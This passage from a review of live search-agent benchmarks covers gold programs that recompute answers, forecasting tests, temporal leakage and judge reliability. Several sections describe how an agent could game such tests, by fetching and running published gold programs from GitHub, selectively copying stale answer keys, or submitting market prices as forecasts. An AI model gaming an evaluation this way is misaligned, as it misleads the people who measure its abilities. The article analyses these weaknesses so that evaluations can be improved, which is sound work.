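The three authors work on the search engine Keenable, which they rank first with 75% of the possible score over seven days. Exa scored 74%, Perplexity 59% and Google 53%. A one-point lead means little on a test that Keenable designed, but the company has published its code and queries so that others can repeat the comparison.

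New queries prevent a service from memorising results, but developers can still tune it to the kind of query in the test. At finding scientific papers, Keenable went from 10 points behind Google to 32.8 points ahead between 9 July and 18 August. Some or all of this may be real improvement, but only an independent test could show whether it extends to other kinds of searches.

### The trade-off between freshness and reliability

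Few recent facts make good questions. LiveBrowseComp's filters kept about one news article in 460, and Wang and colleagues started with 50,000 names to produce 800 questions. They could not build complex questions from fresh facts alone, so they also allow older facts. An agent may have memorized the older facts and need to search only for the rest.

Fresh facts are also harder to check. A well-known old fact appears in many independent sources, and people have had years to correct mistakes. A recent one may appear in a single report, or in several copied from one another. Zhang and colleagues collect articles for only 11 days after an event, so they miss later corrections. They exclude answers that are likely to change, but nobody can recognise every early mistake in advance.

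Measures against memorisation make this problem worse. Models are less likely to learn about obscure events or guess the answers to questions about them, but question writers have fewer sources for verifying those answers. Wang and colleagues require two further sources for each fresh fact, which is a reasonable compromise, though it excludes true facts that only one source has reported.

The questions then begin to age as soon as the makers publish them. Just before a release retires,

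age of its oldest fact = period covered + time to build + time until renewal

RealTimeQA asked about the past week and replaced its questions a week later, so its facts were at most about two weeks old. A LiveNewsBench test set covers two months and stays current for three, so its oldest facts are at least five months old by the time the next set replaces it. EvoBrowseComp's oldest facts are more than a year old by the same point. By then, newer models may have learned about the events or seen the published questions.

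Research papers go out of date in the same way. When Zhang and colleagues had a poster at the machine-learning conference ICML in summer 2026, the events behind the paper's scores were more than six months old.

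## Keeping the question and recomputing its answer

A question such as "What is the latest closing price of Beijing Automotive?" never needs replacing because only its answer changes. Some benchmark makers therefore keep the question and run a gold program to get the current answer for each test.

### From a stored answer to a stored program

An item in an ordinary benchmark is a pair (q, a), where q is the question and a is the gold answer. In RT-QA, a benchmark from April 2026, Zhou and colleagues change the pair to (q, w), where w is the gold program. The gold answer at time t is then

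a_t = Exec(w, t)

which means the result of running w at time t. For the share-price question, w might request the company's daily prices from a data service, select the most recent trading day and return the closing price. It would return one price on 14 September 2026 and another the next day, without anyone editing the question or the program.

This removes the limit on manual revision, because a program can fetch the answer within an hour of the agent's run. An answer that changes once a week on average would then be out of date about 0.3% of the time, by the formula given earlier for FreshQA. Benchmark makers can therefore ask about share prices, weather warnings and concert listings.

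A gold program has to keep working for as long as the question is in use, whereas the database queries in *LiveSearchBench* only have to work once, when the question is built.

### FINSEARCHCOMP, the forerunner

Hu and colleagues posted FINSEARCHCOMP in September 2025, about seven months before RT-QA appeared. Finance experts wrote the questions by hand. For each question about a current value, such as the latest opening price of Starbucks or the day's exchange rate between the US dollar and the Thai baht, the researchers stored code that requests the value from a financial data service. Experts compared the results with live data to check that they were correct and current. The researchers grade answers after the markets close, when most prices have stopped moving.

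Only 244 of the 635 questions work this way. The other 391 are about the past and have stored answers, so they can leak like the questions in any fixed benchmark. Models could rarely answer the live questions from memory. Hu and colleagues tested seven models without search, and all seven scored zero on the 134 live questions about global markets. On the 110 about Greater China, one scored 2.2% and the other six scored zero.

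Building the benchmark took about 240 hours of experts' time. RT-QA and *LiveSearch* both automate most of this work. RT-QA's programs get answers from public web pages, while those in *LiveSearch* query a proprietary financial database.

### How an agent writes RT-QA's programs

Many facts that change daily are not available through a data service, or only through one that charges for access. Zhou and colleagues therefore use programs that read ordinary web pages. Each program works in three steps:

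1. It reads the current date and converts the relative date in the question, such as "yesterday", into a calendar date.
2. It loads the page in a browser that runs without a visible window.
3. It finds the parts of the page that contain the answer and does any necessary arithmetic, such as averaging three days' temperatures.

The researchers estimate that designing and maintaining such a program by hand takes about four hours. They instead use an agent based on Claude 4.5, giving it an example question and the address of a reliable website that updates often, such as a statistics office's or a stock exchange's. The agent inspects the page's underlying code, writes a question and a Python program to answer it, and runs the program. If the program fails, the agent reads the error message and tries again.

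The agent's instructions forbid fixed dates, fallback answers, and code that catches an error and continues. A broken program should therefore stop with an error message that the agent can act on. Once the program runs, another tool gives the agent the program's answer and a screenshot of the page, and the agent checks that the answer matches the screenshot.

The agent produced a program in 71% of attempts, and 96.3% of those programs passed a manual review, so about 68% of attempts gave a usable program without revision. The researchers revised or discarded the others. They put the human time at three minutes per question and the computing at about 160,000 tokens. At those rates, 320 questions would take 16 hours of human work instead of 1,280. The real saving is probably smaller, because the researchers wrote the harder questions by hand. In three minutes, a person can also do little more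 than compare one answer with one page.

RT-QA has 320 questions in Chinese, although the paper's breakdowns by subject and by difficulty both add up to 322. They cover 12 domains, the largest being finance, weather and cultural events. Nearly half, 154, name their subject directly, such as one that asks for Beijing's average temperature over the past three days. The others describe the subject through clues. A harder version of the Beijing question asks for the temperature in the city that hosted the HICOOL 2025 Global Entrepreneur Summit, and the hardest version gives only the summit's theme. All three versions have the same answer, so the same program works for all of them.

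Programs that read web pages stop working when the websites change their layout. If a program stops with an error, returns nothing or gives an obviously invalid answer, a second agent examines the page again and repairs the code. About 5% of the programs needed this repair during the researchers' test from 10 to 15 January 2026. If 5% broke every six days and nobody repaired them, half would stop working within about 80 days. The true rate may be lower, because some programs may have broken before the test began.

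The repair agent got every broken program running again. But a program can run and still return the wrong answer.

### One question on two consecutive days

Zhou and colleagues illustrate their method with the question "Are there any performances at the National Centre for the Performing Arts tomorrow?" The program adds one day to the current date, opens the Beijing centre's online calendar and checks the linked dates for a match. It then lists that day's performances or, if it finds none, returns a sentence saying so.

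On 31 October 2025, the program returned no performances for the next day. On 1 November, the same program and question returned three: a concert by the Staatskapelle Dresden under Daniele Gatti, a dance drama and a play.

The first answer is probably wrong. "Tomorrow" was 1 November, and the Staatskapelle Dresden's season programme lists concerts at the centre on both 1 and 2 November. Skill and Music's *Between Dresden, Milan and Prague*, an article about Gatti's season, also gives 1 November as the start of the orchestra's China tour. The program's second answer matches the 2 November concert listed in Deutsche Grammophon's *Bruce Liu*, a page of tour dates for the orchestra's piano soloist. These are advance schedules, so the orchestra could have cancelled the first concert, but the tour seems to have gone ahead as planned the next day.

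The change of month may have caused the mistake. If the calendar opened on October, it may have had no link for 1 November, and the program would have found nothing. The paper's figure could also contain an error, since both printed answers give the date as 1 November, although the second should give 2 November.

If the program was at fault, RT-QA's safeguards would probably have missed it. The program ran normally and returned a plausible sentence, so there was no reason to call the repair agent. The rule against fallback answers would not have helped, because "no performances" is sometimes the correct answer. A screenshot of the October calendar would have matched the program's answer. A reviewer who tried the program in the middle of a month would have seen it work, and the six-day test in January did not include a change of month.

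An error like this is harder to correct than a wrong stored answer, which only has to be fixed once. A faulty program keeps producing new wrong answers, though it may be right on most days. In RT-QA, one faulty program affects about two questions on average, because the harder versions reuse the programs of the direct ones. When the program is wrong, an agent that finds the right answer loses the point on each question.

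Benchmark makers could catch more of these errors by testing each program on awkward dates, such as the last day of a month or a public holiday, and by comparing its answers with a second source. If several agents agree on an answer that differs from the gold answer, the gold answer may be wrong, though the agents may all have copied the same unreliable page.

### LiveSearch and questions that start from data

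*LiveSearch*, published by Wang and colleagues in October 2026, takes its gold answers from a financial data service instead of web pages. The service accepts 96 types of request and returns dated records with labelled fields. A program can request the field "closing price" by name, so a new page layout can't break it.

Each question has a gold program and a rule for matching answers to the program's result. The program sends one or more requests to the service, then applies an extractor, a short instruction that selects a record, reads one field and formats the value. For the Beijing Automotive question, the extractor selects the latest daily record and reads the closing price. An extractor can't contain conditions of the form "if nothing is found, answer none". When the service has no data for a question, the researchers leave the question out of that day's test.

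Most question writers start with a question and then look for the answer. Wang and colleagues start with the data:

1. **Collecting responses:** Software sends requests about sample companies, funds and indices. It picks names at 11 levels of web visibility, based on how many search results mention them, so that the sample includes obscure names as well as famous ones.
2. **Listing possible answers:** For each response, the software lists every value that an extractor could read. It removes technical fields, such as page numbers, and values that never change.
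3. **Writing the question:** A language model decides which values are worth asking about and writes a question for each. It can't change which value the extractor selects.
4. **Checking the result:** The software runs the extractor and compares the result with the value that the language model gave. For numbers, the two must agree within 1%. The units must match too, and the question must not contain an absolute date.

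The software then reuses each accepted question for other companies by changing the name. This produced 3,320 questions from 34 types of request. To study changing answers, the researchers first dropped the question types that all five models in a trial answered correctly. They then used 153 of the remaining questions whose answers they expected to change daily.

Questions cannot contain absolute dates, so their wording stays valid. A question can refer to "the most recent trading day" but not to "14 September" or a named quarter. The exact dates are in the programs' requests. A daily job updates these dates, runs the programs and saves a snapshot of the answers. The snapshot records each value before and after formatting, the period it refers to and the exact request that produced it. The job takes the date from the test rather than the computer's clock, which could be set to another time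 zone.

Wang and colleagues emphasise that no person or language model chooses the gold answers. But a language model writes the description of each value, and that description can be wrong. Suppose it wrote "price change" for a figure that the service had adjusted for past dividends and share splits. The program would return the adjusted figure every day, while the question appeared to ask for the unadjusted one. The 1% check wouldn't reveal the error, because the language model works from the same response as the extractor. A later step rewrites ambiguous questions and may catch some of these cases.

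| | FINSEARCHCOMP, live part | RT-QA | LiveSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of gold answers | Financial data services | Public web pages | One proprietary data service |
| Author of the questions | Finance experts | An agent, with people writing the harder versions | A language model |
| Author of the programs | The researchers | An agent | Software that lists every possible extractor |
| Live questions | 244 | 320 | 153 in the study of changing answers |
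| Time of the run | After the markets close | At the same time as the agent's attempt | Once a day |
| If the program returns nothing | The judge gives no score | A repair agent rewrites the program | The question drops out for the day |

### How quickly a copied answer key expires

Wang and colleagues compared the snapshots from 14, 15 and 16 September 2026. The programs returned answers to 109 of the 153 questions on all three days. Of these 109 answers, 76 (70%) changed at least once, and 56 were different on each of the three days.

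The researchers then tested how well an old answer key would score. They submitted the answers from one snapshot as if an agent had given them on a later day, and marked them under the benchmark's usual rules. The previous day's answers failed on 66 questions on 15 September and 68 on 16 September.

| Date of the copied answers | Date of the test | Failed | Accepted | Score from copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
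| 14 September | 15 September | 66 | 43 | 39.4% |
| 15 September | 16 September | 68 | 41 | 37.6% |
| 14 September | 16 September | 71 | 38 | 34.9% |

An agent that only copied yesterday's answers would therefore score about 39% or 38%, roughly half of what the tested models scored by searching. The same agent would score 100% on a fixed benchmark.

A copied answer key loses most of its accuracy on the first day and much less on the second. The score from copying fell from 100% to 39.4% after one day and to 34.9% after two, because the benchmark mixes answers that change quickly with answers that change slowly. Of the 81 questions about share trading and daily valuations, 71 had answers that changed over the three days, compared with only five of the other 28. The answer to one question, about a Chinese deposit rate, was still the 1.30% recorded on 15 January when September came, so a key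 copied in late January would still have been right about it.

An answer can stay the same even when the program works correctly. Of the 33 answers that stayed the same, 17 came from records for a new period in which the value happened to be the same, at least after rounding. The other 16 came from data with no new period.

Four answers from 14 September were wrong on 15 September but correct again on 16 September. In three of these cases, the value had returned to where it started. In the fourth, the answers matched only because of rounding. The question asked for the daily price change of a Hong Kong stock, which was −0.01, 0.005 and −0.005 Hong Kong dollars on the three days. The benchmark rounds to two decimal places, so the gold answers were −0.01, 0.01 and −0.01.

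Old answers are more likely to become right again when a question has few possible answers. A share price can take many values, but a question about whether the price rose or fell has only two main answers, so yesterday's answer will often be right today.

A more careful agent could still gain from an old key by copying only the slow answers. Suppose an agent gets 75% of the questions right by searching. If it copied the 33 answers that stayed the same and searched for the other 76, it would score

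33/109 + (76/109) × 0.75 ≈ 83%

which is a gain of about eight points. This assumes that its searches are equally accurate on both groups of questions. It would also have to know which answers change slowly, but it could guess that a deposit rate changes less often than a share price. Benchmark makers can reduce this gain by removing slow questions or by reporting their scores separately.

The 70% figure comes from a single three-day period and from questions whose answers the researchers expected to change daily. The full collection also includes answers that change weekly, monthly, quarterly or yearly, so a copied answer key to all 3,320 questions would stay accurate longer. Zhou and colleagues did not run a similar test on RT-QA, but some of its answers change weekly or monthly, so a copied key would probably stay accurate longer there too.

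### What a published program gives away

RT-QA's questions and programs are on GitHub, where an agent could find them during a test. The program for the arts centre question, for example, would point it to the centre's calendar. For the harder questions, the program also reveals the subject that the clues are meant to hide, because the same program answers the direct version of the question.

Agents in Zhou and colleagues' test could search and open pages but couldn't run code. An agent with a code tool could run the gold program itself and submit the result, which would match the gold answer even when that answer was wrong. Because the result would be current, comparing it with old snapshots wouldn't reveal the copying. An auditor would have to find the visit to GitHub in the agent's log.

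A program in *LiveSearch* reveals less because the tested agents couldn't run it: it calls a data service they can't use. They could still learn from the program exactly which measure the question refers to, which matters when several websites publish slightly different versions of the same figure.

Unchanging questions also let developers prepare for a test without seeing any program. A developer could practise on RT-QA's 320 questions until a model had learned which website has the answer to each one. This isn't entirely a fault, because an agent is more useful if it knows where official information is published. But the score would then be a poor measure of how well the agent finds sources for new questions. Wang and colleagues reduce the problem by dividing companies and funds between a training set and a test set, so that no name appears in both. The same types of question appear in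 both sets, so a model can still learn where to find, for example, the trading volume of any Hong Kong stock.

If the programs were private, outsiders couldn't check them for mistakes, which is also the drawback of a private answer key. Zhou and colleagues published the arts centre example, so anyone can compare its answer with a concert schedule.

### Checking the gold answers from outside

Outside researchers can't freely use the data service behind *LiveSearch*, but Wang and colleagues offer documentation of its requests and responses, dated snapshots of the gold answers and controlled access for running tests. With a snapshot, another group can repeat the marking and check a closing price against the stock exchange's own figures. Measures that each data company calculates in its own way are much harder to check.

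Hu and colleagues tried to keep such measures out of FINSEARCHCOMP. For share prices, they ask only for the unadjusted figure, because databases adjust for dividends and splits in different ways. They also warn that data companies define earnings differently when calculating price-to-earnings ratios, and that a cryptocurrency's price depends on the exchange.

*LiveSearch* includes adjusted prices, such as that of the Hong Kong stock whose old answer became right again. If two respected sources give different adjusted figures, the benchmark counts only its own provider's figure as correct, unless the difference is small enough for the matching rule. An agent can then lose a point for using the other source, even if the question didn't specify an adjustment method. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that any errors in the provider's data also become errors in the gold answers.

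RT-QA has the opposite weakness. Anyone can run its programs on today's web pages, but usually not on last month's. A program that reads current weather warnings can't recover the warnings from 12 January if the website has deleted them. To check a score from that day, a researcher would need a saved copy of the page as well as the program's answer. A *LiveSearch* snapshot preserves the answer and the request that produced it, but the researcher still has to trust the provider's data.

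Both benchmarks also depend on organisations with no obligation to support them. A website may start to block automated visits, and a data company may close a service or change a definition. Even in normal operation, only about 110 of the 153 questions in *LiveSearch* were usable each day. Some concern events that don't happen daily, such as block trades, which are very large trades often arranged privately.

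### Why programs suit simple questions

A gold program follows a fixed route to a known source, so it is poorly suited to questions like BrowseComp's, which are hard because there are many possible answers to work through. A program that could reliably find an obscure television series from a few clues would itself be a strong search agent, and its answers would need checking.

Questions with gold programs therefore tend to be simple look-ups. Hu and colleagues rate their live questions the easiest of the three groups in FINSEARCHCOMP. They estimate that an analyst needs one or two minutes for each, compared with 15 to 60 minutes for a complex question about the past. All 153 questions in the *LiveSearch* study need only one request to the data service, although the program format allows several.

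Many of these look-ups don't separate strong agents. In a pilot, Wang and colleagues gave 86 questions to 11 models, which all solved the same 41 questions and failed the same 10. Only the other 35 could affect the ranking. The 10 unsolved questions may have been very hard, but some may have had wrong or ambiguous gold answers.

Programs can produce harder questions when the answer depends on a complete list. One RT-QA question asks which NBA team scored the most points in a game over the past three days. A program can quickly read every result and pick the highest score, but an agent has to find the results for all three days and make sure it hasn't missed a game.

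RT-QA's clues also add difficulty, but they can lose their effect. The host city of the 2025 HICOOL summit won't change, so a model trained in 2027 may already know that it was Beijing. For that model, the harder version of the question is no harder than the direct one. The question remains live because the model still has to look up the temperature, but it no longer tests a search with several steps.

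Benchmark makers could replace the clues from time to time and keep the programs. A new clue about Beijing needs a writer and a reviewer but no new code. They could also write clues whose answers change over time, for example by asking for the temperature in the home city of the team that currently leads a league. Memorised answers to either part would soon be out of date. But the final answer would then depend on two programs, and if the first returned the wrong team without an error, the second would return an accurate temperature for the wrong city.

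## Asking about events that have not yet happened

If a benchmark asks about a future event, the answer is not in the model's training data or on the web when the agent responds. An agent that copies a gold program can still get today's share price, but it cannot get the result of next month's election that way. It can only search for evidence about what is likely, so most of these benchmarks ask for a probability and test forecasting as well as searching.

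### One question from writing to scoring

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that consists entirely of questions about future events. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise at least 10% above the current month's figure.

A program writes the question from a template, using ACLED, a database of conflicts and protests. It does this ten days before forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey human forecasters. Teams with AI systems receive the question only 24 hours before the deadline. A team's agent might search for planned strikes, recent unrest and earlier monthly counts, then submit a probability of 20%. After the deadline, the team can't change its forecast. Suppose the question resolves 30 days later, meaning its outcome becomes known. A nightly program reads the new count from ACLED. If the count has risen by only 4%, the answer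 is no.

The benchmark then calculates a Brier score, which the meteorologist G. W. Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The forecast of 20% scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. If protests had risen by 10% or more, the same forecast would have scored 0.64. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

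The score rewards honest probabilities. Suppose an event really has a 70% chance of happening:

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

The accurate forecast has the best average score, but the overconfident one scores better whenever the event happens, which is seven times out of ten. One question is therefore very weak evidence of who forecasts better.

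### ForecastBench and FutureX

ForecastBench takes its questions from nine sources. Dataset questions, like the one about Niger, come from five sources of regularly updated data, including Yahoo! Finance and Wikipedia. Market questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets such as Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The price of a contract serves as the crowd's estimate of the event's probability. New questions come out every two weeks. For each dataset question, Karger and colleagues ask for forecasts at eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

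In July 2024, 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, answered a sample of 200 questions. The superforecasters' median forecasts had a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the public and 0.122 for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model was given the market prices, and the best score for a model without them was 0.136. Giving models recent news articles did not improve their scores.

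FutureX, which Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced, is aimed more directly at agents with search tools. Its software gathers new questions from the web, records the agents' predictions, and collects the answers once the events are over. Agents choose from a list, rank several items or predict a number. According to *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026), they submit their predictions every Wednesday, and the total score weights four levels of difficulty:

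- Questions with a few options count for 10%.
- Questions that have several answers and need a wide search count for 20%.
- Open-ended questions about fairly stable matters count for 30%.
- Open-ended questions about volatile matters count for 40%.

The hardest questions to predict therefore have the most influence on the ranking.

The software company H2O.ai reported in *H2O AI Super Agent Ranks 2 Worldwide on FutureX Overall Leaderboard* (2026) that its agent ranked second on 31 July. An earlier version had ranked first with a score of 56.0, according to *H2O.ai Super Agent Tops FutureX Leaderboard*. That version used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and combined several predictions by majority vote and other methods. Combining predictions may have contributed as much to its lead over other companies' agents as better searching did.

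### AI and human forecasters in late 2026

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a July 2026 report from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, ranked a system from Cassi AI first. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines the forecasts of several models. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters, as was the accuracy of entries from xAI and Google DeepMind.

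The superforecasters had made no new forecasts for the benchmark since 2024, so they and the AI systems answered different questions. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty, but it acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* raises the sound objection that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually beat the human score by luck.

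Metaculus, a forecasting site, has people and AI systems answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In the 2026 results, four of the professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

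Specialised forecasting systems are ahead of general models such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates the gap at about six months and expects the general models to match top human forecasters by the end of the year.

### Copying the market price

An agent can't look up the outcome of a future event, but it can still copy someone else's forecast. ForecastBench gives participants the market price from the day the question was created, and an agent with web access can find a newer price.

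In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how well a forecaster would do by submitting the market price it was shown. ForecastBench now converts its scores into an index on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one that always answers 50% scores 50. In August 2026, copying the price would have scored 70.9 on market questions. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6, but 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than copying.

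The benchmark's own test models depended heavily on the price. They scored 51.5 without it, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored even higher by submitting the price unchanged.

Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the market. This comparison is harsher than the article's wording implies, because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, ten days later than the price in the prompt. It is also hard to tell which agents copied the market price. One anonymous entry came within half a percentage point of it on 67% of questions, but on half of all market questions the price was within five points of 0% or 100%, where independent forecasters would often agree with it.

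An agent can score well on market questions by copying the market price, so a high score is weak evidence of skilled searching unless it is clearly better than the score from copying. This is less of a problem for dataset questions, since most have no market price to copy.

### Using past events and hiding the outcome

Forecasting tests are slow. ForecastBench waits 50 days before it adds a new model to its main leaderboard, because earlier results are too unreliable. GPT-5 first took part on 31 August 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute scheduled its score for 20 October.

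To avoid waiting for outcomes, researchers can ask about past events and stop the agent from seeing anything published after a chosen date. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, calls this pastcasting. The company says a full test costs about $2,000 and reports that agents rank in much the same order as on live questions.

Pastcasting brings back both kinds of contamination. The model must not remember the outcome, so each question set becomes unusable for newer models as training cutoffs move forward. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* describes a set for models with cutoffs before October 2025, which excludes Claude Opus 4.7 because its cutoff is in January 2026.

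The search tool must also hide everything that happened later, which is harder than it sounds. Suppose an agent has to predict New York's 2025 mayoral election using only pages from before June of that year. Later information can reach it in at least three ways:

- **Edited pages:** A biography of Zohran Mamdani that first appeared in 2024 may pass the date filter, although its current text says that he won. An old news article may also have a sidebar with today's headlines.
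- **Wrong dates:** A search engine may take the date of an article from the wrong part of the page and treat a report on the result as an earlier one.
- **Ranking:** People linked to and read more about Mamdani after he won. An old profile of him may therefore appear near the top of today's results, even if few people would have found it in May 2025. The profile contains nothing new, but its position is a clue.

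Search engines' date filters often let through information from after the cutoff date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested the filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on nearly 400 resolved questions each. Google returned at least one page with major post-cutoff information for 71% of the questions, and a page that directly revealed the answer for 41%. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

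The researchers then gave retrieved pages to the model gpt-oss-120b. With leak-free pages it had a Brier score of 0.24, slightly better than always answering 50%. With leaky pages it scored 0.10, close to the superforecasters' 0.096 on ForecastBench. The two scores are not directly comparable because the questions were different, but a leak this large could make a poor forecaster appear as accurate as an expert. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims about AI forecasters, casts doubt on one early near-human result on 177 past questions, partly because Google may have misdated some of the articles.

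A date filter can change an agent's answers without blocking every later page. In *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025) had agents fill in missing words in the abstracts of famous scientific papers. They limited Google searches to pages from up to three years before publication, up to the publication date, or up to three years after it. The limit affected how closely the completed text matched the original, though less so for stronger models. They did not check whether later pages got through the filter, and the models may have remembered some of the abstracts.

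### Perplexity's dated search

A search company can reduce these leaks by storing old versions of pages. In November 2026 Perplexity introduced Time Machine, which returns stored copies from before a chosen date, up to a year back. AI in Testing Daily's *Freezing Search, Agent Discovery, and Data Retention* (2026) reports that in the company's own test on Polymarket questions, the score was 0.94 with the live web and 0.77 with Time Machine. Perplexity's automated checks found information from after the chosen date in under 0.5% of cases and a snapshot date on nearly 99% of pages.

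These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and the summary does not explain how Perplexity calculated the score. The fall of 0.17 is what we would expect if agents could look up outcomes on the live web and the cutoff hid many of them. Some outcomes could still have leaked past the cutoff and contributed to the 0.77. A better comparison would be the same agent's score on the same questions, asked before the events happened.

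The leakage figure may also sound safer than it is. If 0.5% of pages leak and an agent sees 20 pages per question, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 10%

The figure is 39% with 100 pages, about the number that El Lahib and colleagues retrieved from Google per question. Both figures assume that leaks are spread evenly across questions, and fewer questions are affected if the leaks cluster on a few. Perplexity's percentage therefore can't be compared directly with the 71% for Google, which counts questions instead of pages.

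Stored copies solve the problem of edited pages, but search rankings can still leak later information if the search engine orders old pages by their current popularity. Checking the text for later facts would miss this leak. Researchers can avoid it by giving agents a fixed document collection with its own search index.

### Luck, and the difference between finding and judging

Forecasting tests need many questions because chance has a large effect on scores. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites an estimate that a forecaster whose probabilities contain a good deal of random error would still beat a perfect forecaster in 24% of 50-question tournaments. Questions about related events add less information than the same number of independent questions, since a single surprise, such as a market crash, can decide dozens of them.

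A bigger problem for testing search is that the score depends on both search and forecasting skill. Suppose one agent finds an important report suggesting that an event is more likely, but cautiously forecasts 60%. Another misses the report and forecasts 70% because such events are common. If the event happens, the first scores 0.16 and the second 0.09, so the agent that searched better gets the worse score.

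Researchers disagree about how much search matters in forecasting. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, argues that it may be the most important part. But in the Metaculus tournament of early 2026, eleven bots used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search set-ups, and *FutureEval Spring Results* found no clear difference between their scores. The search services may all have found the main news, or the tournament may have been too noisy to reveal a difference, since even the ten best bots' scores had confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide. The choice of search system did make a large difference on LiveNewsBench's questions.

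Benchmark makers could separate search from judgement by giving several agents the same evidence and asking each for a probability. Differences in their scores would then come mainly from judgement. They could also have one model make forecasts from the evidence each agent collected, so that differences came mainly from search. Prophet Arena, another live forecasting benchmark, already supplies models with prepared background material, according to *ForeDreamer* (2026).

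## Scoring and comparing runs made on different days

Agents that answer a forecasting question before the same deadline are all scored against the same outcome. The correct answer to a time-varying question, however, can change between one agent's run and the next, so researchers have to decide which moment each question refers to. They also have to work out whether a difference between two scores comes from the agents, the day or chance.

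### Reading the gold answer and the agent together

A gold answer that was correct in the afternoon can be wrong by the evening. One RT-QA question asks for the latest winning numbers in a Chinese lottery, which usually holds its draw at 21:15 on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Sundays. If the program that produces the gold answer runs at 21:00 on a Sunday and the agent runs at 22:00, the agent is marked wrong for finding the new numbers. Zhou and colleagues therefore run the program at the same time as the agent and include that time in the prompt.

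*LiveSearch* computes its gold answers only once a day. This works because Wang and colleagues excluded data that change by the minute. Their prompt gives the agent the date of the test.

The timing also matters for benchmarks without stored answers. On *EverydayBench*, for example, finished work scored lower when it was marked late. But when Huang and colleagues did fresh runs of three agents 30 days apart and had each run marked promptly, the agents' ranking stayed the same. Late marking therefore seems to be a bigger problem than an interval between runs, although these three agents' scores were far apart.

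### Three dates behind one answer

A question about the latest value involves the date of the test, the last date that the data request covers, and the date of the record that comes back. These are often different. On 16 September 2026, *LiveSearch* had these dates for three of its questions:

| Question | Last date in the request | Date of the record |
|---|---|---|
| A US share price | 15 September | 15 September |
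| Trading volume of a rarely traded Hong Kong stock | 16 September | 15 September |
| A Chinese deposit rate | 16 September | 15 January |

For US shares, the benchmark uses the last trading session with settled figures, so the test on Monday 14 September asked for prices up to Friday 11 September. An agent that knows only the test date may report a price from a session still in progress, and the judge will mark it wrong. An agent could also reject the correct deposit rate because the figure is eight months old.

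The Hong Kong stock is a harder case. *LiveSearch* treats the latest session as the most recent one in which the stock traded, but public pages may show zero volume for a later day. Wang and colleagues list the zero as an error. But a reader could reasonably take "latest trading day" to mean the last day the exchange was open, so the question should define the term.

Time zones can also change an answer. One RT-QA question is about the highest-scoring NBA team of the past three days, not counting today. Some pages date Charlotte's 150-point game to 10 January 2026, the American date, and others to 11 January, the Beijing date. If the question is asked on 14 January, the three days are 11 to 13 January, so the game counts only by the Beijing date. A harder version of the question gives 28 October 2025 as the date of another game, which an American game log lists under 27 October. This suggests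 that the question writers used Beijing dates, but the question includes no instruction to use them.

### How close an answer has to be

Each question in *LiveSearch* has one of three matching rules:

- The exact rule rounds the agent's answer to the precision of the gold answer and requires the two to be equal. If the gold answer is 12.35, then 12.347 is correct.
- The approximate rule compares the two numbers at the precision of the less precise one, but to at least two decimal places. It also accepts the unrounded gold value and any answer within a fixed percentage of the gold answer.
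- The semantic rule accepts different wording with the same meaning.

All three numerical rules convert units first and fail any answer with the wrong sign. The language model that writes a question also proposes its rule, but software overrides that choice if the model picked the exact rule for a percentage or another value that looks calculated. All 109 questions in the September comparison used the approximate rule.

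Wang and colleagues describe an error in which some agents reported a Chinese government bond yield of 1.247% from a data aggregator, while the official figure was 1.2439%. The relative difference is about 0.25%, so the rule presumably allows less than that. The judge model receives the rule's name but no numerical limit, so two judges could treat a borderline answer differently.

Rounding to two decimal places can hide a change. One Hong Kong stock's opening price fell from 0.039 to 0.038 Hong Kong dollars, but the gold answer stayed at 0.04. Rounding can also exaggerate a tiny change, as a move from 0.0349 to 0.0351 would raise the gold answer from 0.03 to 0.04, an apparent increase of a third. Rounding made little difference across the 109 questions, where 77 unrounded values changed and 76 rounded ones did. Benchmark makers could avoid the problem for very cheap shares by rounding to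 significant figures instead of decimal places.

### Checking the judge against people

RT-QA's judge model, GPT-5.2, agreed with human markers on at least 108 of 109 answers in each of three runs. However, all the answers came from Qwen3-235B, which averaged only 31% on the benchmark, so about two-thirds of them were probably wrong, and many of those would have been easy to mark. Even a judge that made no errors on 109 answers could have a true error rate of up to about 3%. A stronger check would include nearly correct answers from every model.

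GPT-5.2 judged the test and also took it, ranking fourth of eight. It had little scope for favouritism because the judge's prompt instructed it to extract the final answer and compare it with the gold answer, without solving the question again.

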